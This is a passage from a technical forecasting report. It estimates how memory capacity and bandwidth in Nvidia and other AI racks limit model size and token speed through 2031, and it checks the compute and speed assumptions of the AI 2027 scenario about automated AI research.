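| 2030 | 4 groups of 8 Kyber racks | 2,900 trillion | 1 × 10²⁹ | 26 trillion | 790 trillion |
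| 2031 | No estimate | No estimate | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 48 trillion | 1,400 trillion |

(Kyber is Nvidia's planned larger rack. The sparsity is 8 until 2027 and 30 from 2028.)

Memory limited model size most in 2024, when the best model for the available training compute would have been more than three times as large as the servers could run at the target speed. From 2028, even very sparse models fit in memory, and training compute becomes the limit.

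The history of model sizes is consistent with a memory limit, but demand could also explain it. GPT-4 reportedly had more than a trillion parameters in 2023, and for years few released models were much larger. Pope calls the move to larger scale-up systems "a huge unlock" and notes that Google had them long before Nvidia. Epoch AI attributes the small models to demand instead. After ChatGPT, developers spent so much on serving users that training smaller models on more text saved money. Meta, for example, used far more compute for Llama 3 70B than for Llama 2 70B without making the model larger. Both causes probably contributed, so the small models of 2024 don't prove that memory was the main limit.

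Nesov also guesses that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had about 7 trillion parameters and came out before there were GB200 racks to run it. On servers with eight B200s each, a model that size would have needed a pipeline of five servers and reached at most 44 tokens per second. OpenAI hasn't published the model's size, so these figures are only an illustration.

### How much the guesses matter

Sparsity changes the forecast most. At a sparsity of 30 instead of 8, the same method gives the 2026 model about 30 trillion total parameters, which is three times as many as at 8 and slightly more than memory allows. Nesov chose 8 partly because racks couldn't hold the sparser models until 2028.

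The amount of training data matters less. Once data are scarce, model size is inversely proportional to the square root of the supply. Doubling the supply from 200 trillion to 400 trillion different tokens would reduce the 2028 model from 240 trillion parameters to about 170 trillion. One commenter on the forecast doubted the 200 trillion figure because nobody outside the companies knows how much video, audio and user-written code they have collected.

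The training budgets are extrapolations too. Nesov expects each leading AI company to have 10 gigawatts of its own computing capacity by the end of 2027 and 40 by the end of 2030. He expects them to use about a third of that capacity for pretraining at first. With half the compute in 2028, the model would be about 40% smaller.

Pope doubts that developers use long pipelines. They probably run a model on one rack or at most two, because each hop between racks can add milliseconds per token. If weights filled half of one rack, the limit would be 14 trillion parameters on GB200 and 21 trillion on Rubin. The 10-trillion-parameter model of 2026 would fit, but the 30-trillion-parameter model of 2027 would fit only if its weights took up nearly three quarters of a Rubin rack.

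### If Nvidia's larger racks are late

The jump in 2028 depends on Kyber, Nvidia's planned rack design, which is supposed to link 144 processor packages. The present design, Oberon, links 72. Nesov assumes that Nvidia will release Kyber in 2027 and that customers will have installed enough of the racks a year later.

In July 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber would be delayed to 2028. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) attributes the delay to a circuit board that connects the processors to the switches. The board has 78 layers, measures almost a square meter, and replaces more than 20,000 cables. Nvidia had planned to join two Oberon racks back to back as a stopgap, but reportedly dropped the plan after its largest customers objected to running two cabinets as one machine.

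Nvidia replied, "Our roadmap is intact", without saying whether it meant the original roadmap. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* that Nvidia's chief executive later promised large volumes of the ordinary Rubin racks but didn't address the Kyber report. Tu (2026) reports in *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* that suppliers in Taiwan said a delay was unlikely to change Nvidia's chip roadmap. Even if they are right, a delay could still affect the bound, which depends on the rack as well as the chip.

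The chip has changed too. Nesov assumes 16 memory stacks per package and 110 TB per rack. The 110 TB figure was already cautious, since Nvidia's first slides listed 150 or 365 TB, according to Lockwood. Rubin Ultra now appears to have two processor dies and eight stacks per package. Wccftech expects Nvidia to compensate by putting more packages on each board, which could keep the rack at its planned capacity. The table shows the bound for 2028 in each case, with four racks in the pipeline.

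| Situation in 2028 | Memory per rack | Bound on total parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Kyber as Nesov assumed | 110 TB | 442 trillion |
| Kyber on time, 144 packages with eight stacks each | 55 TB | 221 trillion |
| Kyber late, Rubin Ultra in Oberon racks | 28 TB | 110 trillion |
| Kyber late, ordinary Rubin racks | 21 TB | 83 trillion |

In all but the first case, the 240-trillion-parameter model no longer fits, and memory is again the limit. Developers could respond by training a less sparse model. At a sparsity of 8, Nesov's method gives 9.4 trillion active parameters and 75 trillion in total, which would fit even on Rubin racks. According to the research Nesov uses, raising sparsity from 8 to 30 has about the same effect as doubling training compute. So the delay would cut the size of the largest model by two thirds, but its effective training compute by only about half.

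The forecasts from 2029 on need even larger systems. In March, Nvidia announced NVL1152, a system for its next generation, Feynman (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026, *Nvidia*). The number in the name matches eight Kyber racks of 144 packages each, the system that Nesov assumes. NVL1152 depends on optical links between racks, and Tom's Hardware reports that SemiAnalysis expects the switches for these links to be ready for production no earlier than Feynman.

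These limits apply only to Nvidia's customers. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) lists rack-scale systems from Amazon, AMD and Google as competition. SemiAnalysis reportedly thinks the Kyber delay gives AMD and Google a chance to offer larger scale-up systems than Rubin Ultra's (龙, *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*). Nesov expects Google's chips to be able to serve 30-trillion-parameter models by early 2027. A delay at Nvidia could therefore hold back some developers while others, such as Google and Anthropic, train larger models.

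### Objections to the forecast

One commenter argued that Nesov relies on an outdated scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size and training data. Chinchilla, the best-known scaling law, is based on much smaller training runs and puts the best ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter. A newer law called Farseer suggests that this ratio rises with compute, which would make the ideal model smaller than Chinchilla predicts.

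Nesov replied that Farseer's experiments stop at 3 × 10²¹ operations, about 7 million times less than the 2028 model would need, and that the forecast uses 240 tokens per parameter, not 20. The commenter answered that Chinchilla's formula explains 99.17% of the variance in Farseer's data, but that the formula's errors follow a clear pattern, which makes it risky to extrapolate.

The dispute hardly matters for 2028, because data would be short under either law. If the best ratio were 480 tokens per parameter instead of 240, Nesov's method would give about 200 trillion total parameters instead of 240 trillion. The ideal model would be smaller but need even more data, and splitting the larger shortfall would bring the model back to almost the same size. This estimate relies on Nesov's rule of splitting the shortfall evenly, which has only loose support from a single paper.

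Another objection is that experts don't have to stay within one scale-up system. DeepSeek's V3 report describes spreading them over many ordinary servers, with a minimum installation of 25.6 TB of memory. If this works for larger models, the size of the rack matters much less. Nesov accepts that this is possible but doubts it would keep very large models fast and cheap, because every layer needs two trips over the slower network.

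The delay alone might be tolerable. A model with 100 layers would make 200 trips, and at 20 microseconds each, these would add 4 ms to a 37.5 ms pass. The lower bandwidth between racks is a greater problem, because a busy server sends thousands of tokens at once. DeepSeek's example shows that the limit isn't absolute, but it doesn't show that a model a hundred times as large could work the same way.

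Nesov adds that the forecast is closer to a minimum than a maximum. The cost of a token depends mostly on active parameters and caches, so developers have little reason to keep total parameters far below what the hardware can hold. Nesov estimates that the 2028 model might cost $33 per million input tokens and $165 per million output tokens, because it would have six times the active parameters of a 2026 model priced at $10 and $50, on chips whose arithmetic costs a little over half as much. Some users of OpenAI's Ultrafast mode already pay more than these prices.

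### Comparison with open models

The leading closed developers don't publish model sizes, so outsiders can't check the forecast of 10 trillion parameters for 2026. The largest open models are well below that size.

| Model | Total parameters | Sparsity | Weights at 4 bits | Share of an eight-chip server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 31 | 0.5 TB | 44% of H200 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 33 | 0.8 TB | 52% of B200 |
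| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 27 | 1.4 TB | 61% of B300 |

Each of these models would take up roughly half the memory of a common eight-chip server. Nesov's rule predicts this for developers who design for servers instead of racks, but a match is easy to find with several servers to choose from. SemiAnalysis lists DeepSeek V4 Pro's experts as stored at 4 bits, so the comparison is realistic for that model.

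The open models are also much sparser than Nesov assumes for 2026. Nesov explains that their Chinese developers have less training compute and can't afford to serve many active parameters, so they fill the remaining memory with experts. With more compute, they could make a better model of the same total size by activating more of its parameters. This explanation is plausible, but the open models are the only direct evidence on sparsity, and they suggest a sparsity of 30. If closed developers also build models this sparse, their largest ones could already be limited by memory.

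### What larger models would gain

Total parameters are a poor measure of capability. Pope cites *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, an older study in which a model with 64 experts and 370 million active parameters did as well as a dense model with 1.3 billion. Increasing the number of experts 64-fold therefore helped about as much as using 3.5 times as many active parameters. Designs have since improved, and better training can also make up for smaller size, as it did in DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash.

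Nesov therefore uses training compute to estimate how much more capable the 2028 model would be. It has 24 times the total parameters of the 2026 model but only 15 times the training compute. Higher sparsity doubles the effective compute to 30 times, and repeating data reduces that to perhaps 20 times. Nesov guesses that the 2028 model would be about as far ahead of the 2026 model as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 is ahead of its earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5.

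The gain from 2028 to 2031 would be smaller. Training compute would grow another 11-fold, but sparsity would stay the same and the shortage of data would get worse. Nesov estimates that this step would be about two thirds the size of the previous one on a logarithmic scale of effective compute.

Forecasters can be fairly confident that a rack with 110 TB of memory could hold a model with 100 trillion parameters, but how much more capable that model would be is mostly a guess. Comparing models to estimate the gain requires guessing how much compute went into several undisclosed ones. Those models also differ in their later training, which has improved a great deal. Nesov warns that new algorithms could change the result at any time.

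## Forecasting the pace of AI research from token speed

AI companies also use their models to develop the next ones, so token speed may affect how fast AI itself improves. The most detailed public estimate of this kind is in AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. Its compute forecast, written by Romeo Dean in April 2025, uses memory bandwidth to measure the hardware that runs models, so the formulas for decode apply directly.

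### The AI 2027 calculation

Dean expects the leading AI company to have its own chip for running models in 2027. The chip he imagines has 60 times the area of an H100, with 360 stacks of HBM4E on top of the processor. The stacks together deliver 720 TB per second and hold 17.8 TB. The model has 10 trillion parameters, which take up 5 TB at 4 bits each.

Dean reserves 1.8 TB for other purposes and fills the remaining 11 TB with caches. Each copy of the model (an agent with its own context) needs 25 GB, so one chip can run 440 copies:

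data read per pass = 5 TB + 440 × 25 GB = 16 TB

speed = 720 TB/s ÷ 16 TB = 45 tokens per second

For maximum speed, Dean instead spreads the model over 10 chips and runs only 10 copies. A pass then reads about 5.3 TB at 7,200 TB per second, so each copy generates about 1,350 tokens per second.

The projection for early 2027 lies between these extremes. The company uses 6% of its computing capacity, or about 4,000 of the chips, to run 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second. These numbers fit a setup in which four chips share one set of weights and serve 300 copies, since 2,880 TB/s ÷ 12.5 TB is 230 per second. Dean puts human thinking at 10 words per second, or about 13 tokens, so each copy would think about 18 times as fast as a person. In the forecast, the company runs 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second by the last quarter of 2027, because it has 2.5 times as many chips and the model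 has shrunk to 2 trillion parameters.

### Checking the assumptions

The 17.8 TB figure for the chip's memory is inconsistent with the 24 GB per stack listed in Dean's notes. At 24 GB each, the chip's 360 stacks would hold only 8.6 TB, which leaves room for about 70 copies beside the weights. Stacks of 48 GB, which SK hynix has sampled, would bring the total to 17.3 TB.

The cache of 25 GB per copy assumes heavy compression. The imagined model has 250 layers, each 50,000 numbers wide, and each copy has 20,000 tokens of context. At 16 bits, with separate keys and values for every head, each copy's cache would take up 1 TB, and a chip could run 11 copies. Dean divides the 1 TB by 10 for grouped-query attention and by another 4 for 4-bit storage.

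Real models have compressed their caches much further. At Kimi K2.6's 35 kilobytes per token, 20,000 tokens take up 0.7 GB. But coding agents have longer contexts than Dean assumed. An average context of 130,000 tokens takes up 4.5 GB in Kimi K2.6 and would take up about 160 GB by Dean's formula, so 25 GB is a defensible middle value.

The model size is harder to defend, because Dean counts "dense-equivalent" parameters. A mixture of experts with 20 trillion total and 2.5 trillion active parameters counts as 10 trillion. Its weights take 10 TB instead of 5, which leaves room for 240 copies per chip instead of 440. If the model is dense, the weights fit but arithmetic becomes a problem. The chip is supposed to match 100 H100s. If its 4-bit rate is four times its 16-bit rate, the arithmetic for 440 copies takes 22 ms, as long as the reading. At 8 bits, the precision given with the final projections,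 the arithmetic takes twice as long.

Dean also assumes that links between chips cause no delay. The table adds two possible delays for a model with 250 layers. The smaller uses the 1.5 microseconds per exchange that Davies and colleagues assume. The larger is based on Jalapeño, OpenAI's first in-house chip. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports a shortest time per token of 1.44 ms for Kimi K2.5, or 24 microseconds for each of its 61 layers. The last column also applies Epoch AI's bandwidth efficiency.

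| Setup | Tokens/s, as forecast | 1.1 ms delay | 5.9 ms delay | 5.9 ms delay, 30% of bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 440 copies on 1 chip | 45 | 43 | 36 | 13 |
| 300 copies on 4 chips | 230 | 183 | 98 | 49 |
| 10 copies on 10 chips | 1,350 | 540 | 151 | 120 |

Dean thought that communication delays were unlikely to change the results much. That holds for many slow copies, but the larger delay makes the fastest setup nine times slower. (The 5.9 ms is somewhat too high, since Jalapeño's 1.44 ms includes some reading, and a single huge chip might exchange results faster.)

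The forecast also errs in the opposite direction by counting only one token per pass. Speculative decoding could yield about three if the model is a mixture of experts with arithmetic capacity to spare. At 49 to 98 passes per second, that would be roughly 150 to 290 tokens per second. The projected 230 is therefore still plausible, but only because the errors roughly cancel.

### What exists in late 2026

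No chip that uses HBM comes close to 720 TB per second, but whole racks exceed it. Tom's Hardware lists 216 GB of HBM4 and 15.4 TB per second for each Jalapeño chip, with 128 chips in a rack, for a total of about 1,970 TB per second.

| System | Processors | Memory | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027's imagined chip | 1 | 17.8 TB | 720 TB/s |
| Vera Rubin rack | 72 | 20.7 TB | 1,382 TB/s |
| Jalapeño rack | 128 | 27.6 TB | 1,971 TB/s |

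Dean was right that an AI company would soon design its own inference chip with AI's help. OpenAI says its models helped the team take its chip, Jalapeño, from initial design to finished design in nine months. But Jalapeño is an ordinary-sized chip, and few are in use. OpenAI plans to begin deploying it by the end of 2026 and, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026), expects greater capacity in 2027.

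The fast links that Dean assumed are also slower than planned. Nvidia cut the speed of the links between Rubin processors from 3.6 to 3.0 TB per second, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026).

The total bandwidth in the forecast already exists. The 4,000 imagined chips would have as much bandwidth as 150,000 Rubin processors, or about 2,100 racks. 박 (2026), in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*, reports that Nvidia now ships more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month, so two months of shipments would be enough. But memory costs more than Dean expected. At the $53 per gigabyte that Bernstein warned of, 17.8 TB of HBM4 would cost about $940,000, while Dean estimated $600,000 for the whole chip.

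Models of known size are much smaller than the one in the forecast. Epoch AI calculates that the weights of Kimi K2.6 take up 500 GB, a tenth of Dean's 5 TB. The largest open model, Kimi K3, has 104 billion active parameters. The leading closed models may be larger.

With a smaller model, a company could run the forecast's 300,000 copies today. If 2,100 Rubin racks ran Kimi K2.6 with 20,000 tokens of context per copy, each copy would generate about 155 tokens per second by Epoch AI's corrected formula, before any gain from speculative decoding. This calculation doesn't test whether a model of that size could do the research.

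The next table compares the forecast with the speeds that customers get. It uses Dean's 13 tokens per second for a person.

| Model | Tokens per second | Multiple of human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53 | 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 54 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 78 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5, fast mode | about 130 | 10 |
| AI 2027, early 2027 | 230 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | up to about 430 | 33 |
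| AI 2027, late 2027 | 430 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras | up to 750 | 58 |

The GPT-6 Astra figure comes from Artificial Analysis, and the Ultrafast row multiplies it by OpenAI's stated speedup of "up to 8 times". The figures for Claude and DeepSeek come from *Claude Debuts Another Opus* and *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*. Standard service is about a quarter as fast as the forecast for early 2027, while the fastest services already match or exceed the forecast for late 2027. The services probably use speculative decoding, so they may make fewer passes per second than they generate tokens.

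The comparison with people is the weakest part of the forecast, because nobody knows how many tokens of a model's reasoning equal an hour of a scientist's. A commenter on Nesov's *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031* applied the comparison to an Anthropic experiment with automated researchers, which cost about $22 per hour of their work. That pays for at most about a million tokens, and a person thinking at 13 tokens per second would need 21 hours to produce that many. But if the model needs ten times as many tokens as a person to reach the same conclusion, a copy running at 230 tokens per second is less than twice as fast as the person.

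### When speed beats numbers

Some research splits up well among many agents. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science. A single agent would need about 100 years to do that much work, and no faster chip could have cut that to 88 hours. If the model resembled Kimi K2.6, about 30 GB200 racks could run that many agents at 60 tokens per second with 128,000 tokens of context each. Running them at 180 tokens per second would take about 1,700 racks.

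Other steps have to follow one another. A proof may need one lemma before anyone can tell which lemma to try next. For a project that has all the chips to itself:

time = tokens in the longest chain ÷ speed + other tokens ÷ (agents × speed)

Suppose a project takes a billion tokens and 1% of them form a single chain. The table compares Dean's two extreme setups on the same ten chips.

| Setup | Time at the forecast speeds | Time with a 5.9 ms delay |
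|---|---|---|
| 4,400 copies | 63 hours | 80 hours |
| 10 copies | 22 hours | 201 hours |

At the forecast speeds, the ten fast copies finish almost three times sooner, even though they produce only a fifteenth as many tokens in total. They would finish first whenever more than 0.3% of the work had to be done in sequence, but network delay raises that threshold to 3%. A forecaster who ignores the delay will therefore overrate small teams of fast agents.

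In practice, a company can run most of the search on slow, cheap copies and give the longest chain to a few fast ones. It also has many projects, so its chips can work on one while another waits for a slow step. Speed then matters most for the projects that everything else is waiting for.

Each additional copy also helps less, because the copies start to repeat each other's ideas. Dean assumes that companies will value speed and the number of copies about equally in 2027, and that because of this repetition they will then shift somewhat toward speed.

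### Faster thinking and slow experiments

Faster tokens could speed up research because research consists of many rounds of having an idea, writing code, running a test and interpreting the result. An agent that thinks 18 times as fast shortens every part of the round except the test. It can also immediately stop a training run that fails in its first minutes, whereas a failed run that people started in the evening may tie up chips until morning.

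Dean accepts the objection that AI research also needs computing power for experiments, which faster thinking doesn't supply. In the forecast, the share of computing capacity used for experiments rises from 4% in 2024 to 35% in late 2027. The share used to run AI researchers stays at 6%, because running more of them would take capacity away from the experiments they need.

Experiments would still become scarce. Dean estimates that OpenAI used about 10,000 H100s for experiments in 2024 and assumes it had 1,000 employees, or 10 chips per employee. In the forecast for early 2027, 300,000 copies share the equivalent of 980,000 H100s, or about three each. Since each copy thinks 18 times as fast as a person, it has about a fiftieth as much computing power for experiments per thought as an employee had in 2024.

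The forecast therefore assumes very steep diminishing returns. Copies that together think as much as 5.3 million people make progress only four times as fast in early 2027. Compared with 1,000 human researchers, that is over 5,000 times as much thinking. If progress follows a simple power law, doubling the amount of thinking speeds it up by about 12%. (This is a rough estimate. The copies at that stage are expert coders and not yet complete researchers, which accounts for part of the low return.)

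Economists describe the dispute with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If thinking and experiments count equally and both start at 1:

output = (½ × thinking^r + ½ × experiments^r)^(1 ÷ r), where r = (elasticity − 1) ÷ elasticity

The table shows how much research output grows when thinking increases and computing power for experiments stays the same.

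| Elasticity | 10 times as much thinking | 100 times as much thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 1.0× | 1.0× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× |
| 2 | 4.3× | 30× |

Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the first estimate of this number for leading AI companies. In their baseline model, thinking and computing power are strong substitutes, as in the last row. Their second model, which allows for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, gives an estimate close to zero. They had little data on wages and research computing, so their results can't settle the question, but they show that the answer depends mainly on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments or have to test ideas at nearly full scale.

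Tasks that only people can do are another limit on the pace of research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks that can't easily replace one another. In this model, better technology lets AI do more research per unit of computing power and, separately, shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Faster memory contributes directly only to the first effect. If people still have to do a tenth of the tasks, agents that are ten times as fast will mostly wait for them. The model leaves out computing power for experiments, so it can't show which limit matters more.

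The best evidence for fast progress comes from work that can be tested quickly and with little compute. OpenAI reports that AI-written programs for Jalapeño ran parts of one of its open models 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than programs written by human experts. Its engineers also used Codex to get three models that weren't in the original plan running at high speed on the chip within two months. Philippe Tillet, who leads inference at OpenAI, told Harris that GPT-6 Astra can write such programs for Nvidia's chips too. This is a feedback loop, in which a model speeds up its own token generation. But an agent can test a program like this in seconds, whereas testing a new training method may take thousands of chips for weeks.

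The record of past forecasts is mixed. The AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress in 2025 ran at 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace. The forecasting company FutureSearch had expected slower progress from the start, partly because of research bottlenecks, but a year later its forecasters wrote that many of the scenario's predictions looked surprisingly close to reality. Neither result isolates the effect of token speed. Most of that period came before AI did much of the research, so it offers little evidence about what happens when agents outnumber experiments.

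### Shorter reinforcement learning runs

Faster generation also shortens some training runs. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behavior more likely. The next round uses the updated model, so the rounds follow one another:

time per round = tokens in the longest attempt ÷ token speed + tools, scoring and updating

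Suppose a run has 1,000 rounds, and in each round the longest attempt takes 100,000 tokens and everything else takes 10 minutes. At 50 tokens per second, a round takes 43 minutes and the run takes 30 days. At 500 tokens per second, a round takes 13 minutes and the run takes 9 days. Adding chips to make more attempts at once wouldn't shorten the longest attempt.

Developers can avoid part of the wait by updating the model before the slowest attempts finish. The model then learns partly from attempts by its older versions, which can make training less stable. With this method, the total number of tokens the system produces matters more than the speed of each attempt, and larger batches help almost as much as faster memory.

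This channel could be larger than the research agents. In AI 2027's forecast for early 2027, later training stages, which focus mainly on reinforcement learning, take 27% of the company's computing capacity and generating artificial training data takes another 27%, while running AI researchers takes 6%. Dean calls this breakdown a best guess, and not all of the combined 54% is token generation. Still, a forecaster who looks only at research agents would miss most of the work that faster generation can speed up.

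Shorter runs help research because each run is also an experiment. A team that gets results in 9 days can correct three mistakes in the time it used to take to find one. Shorter runs save less money than time. If the company speeds up a run by using smaller batches, the run may need more total chip hours, which leaves fewer for other experiments.

### Entering memory gains without counting them twice

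Many capability forecasts extend a trend, such as growth in the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Past improvements in memory helped produce that trend by letting developers run larger models, use longer contexts and generate more tokens in training. A forecaster who extends the trend and then adds extra progress for faster memory counts the same gains twice.

At standard speed, GPT-6 Astra is no faster than GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI seems to have used its hardware and software gains to improve the model or lower costs. The trend in capability already includes any improvement in the model.

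Only a change in the rate of improvement belongs in the forecast:

adjustment to the trend = (projected growth ÷ past growth)^e

Here e measures how strongly progress responds to token speed. The memory bandwidth of an Nvidia processor grew 55% a year from 2022 to 2026, and four more years at that rate would multiply it by 5.8. In the middle case for 2030, bandwidth grows only 2.8-fold, so processors would have about half the bandwidth that the old trend implies. The adjustment is therefore negative in this case, even though memory keeps getting faster.

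The size of the adjustment depends on e. The power law implied by AI 2027's early-2027 figures gives e = 0.16. If token speed kept pace with bandwidth, research in 2030 would be about 11% slower than the trend suggests with that value, and about 30% slower with e = 0.5. Fixed delays weaken the link between bandwidth and token speed, so growth in token speed itself is the better comparison wherever measurements exist.

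AI Futures Project handles other inputs in a similar way. It expects the computing power used for training and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly than before, so it lowers its projection of progress before adding any speedup from AI research. A forecaster could treat memory the same way.

Forecasting models that already include hardware need more care, because they can count the effect of faster memory twice. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes how the group's original model predicts when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model estimates the effective computing power (hardware combined with better software) needed to reach that milestone from the length of coding tasks AI can complete, measured in human working time. Faster memory can bring the milestone closer by adding computing power, but a forecaster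 shouldn't also lengthen the tasks by hand. After the milestone, token speed affects how much research the AI does per day and can enter the forecast as a separate factor.

A forecast can also count the same bandwidth more than once. Doubling the number of agents, their speed and the size of the model takes eight times the bandwidth, so one doubling of bandwidth can't provide all three. The safest method is to fix the total bandwidth first, as Dean does with 4,000 chips, and then divide it among agents, speed and model size.

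A forecaster should make a larger adjustment for a technology that breaks with the past trend. DRAM stacked on the processor, for example, might multiply bandwidth several times within one generation, a jump that past growth wouldn't include. The adjustment should cover only the gain beyond the usual improvement. If a new chip triples token speed in two years when speed would normally have doubled, the forecaster should enter a factor of 1.5.
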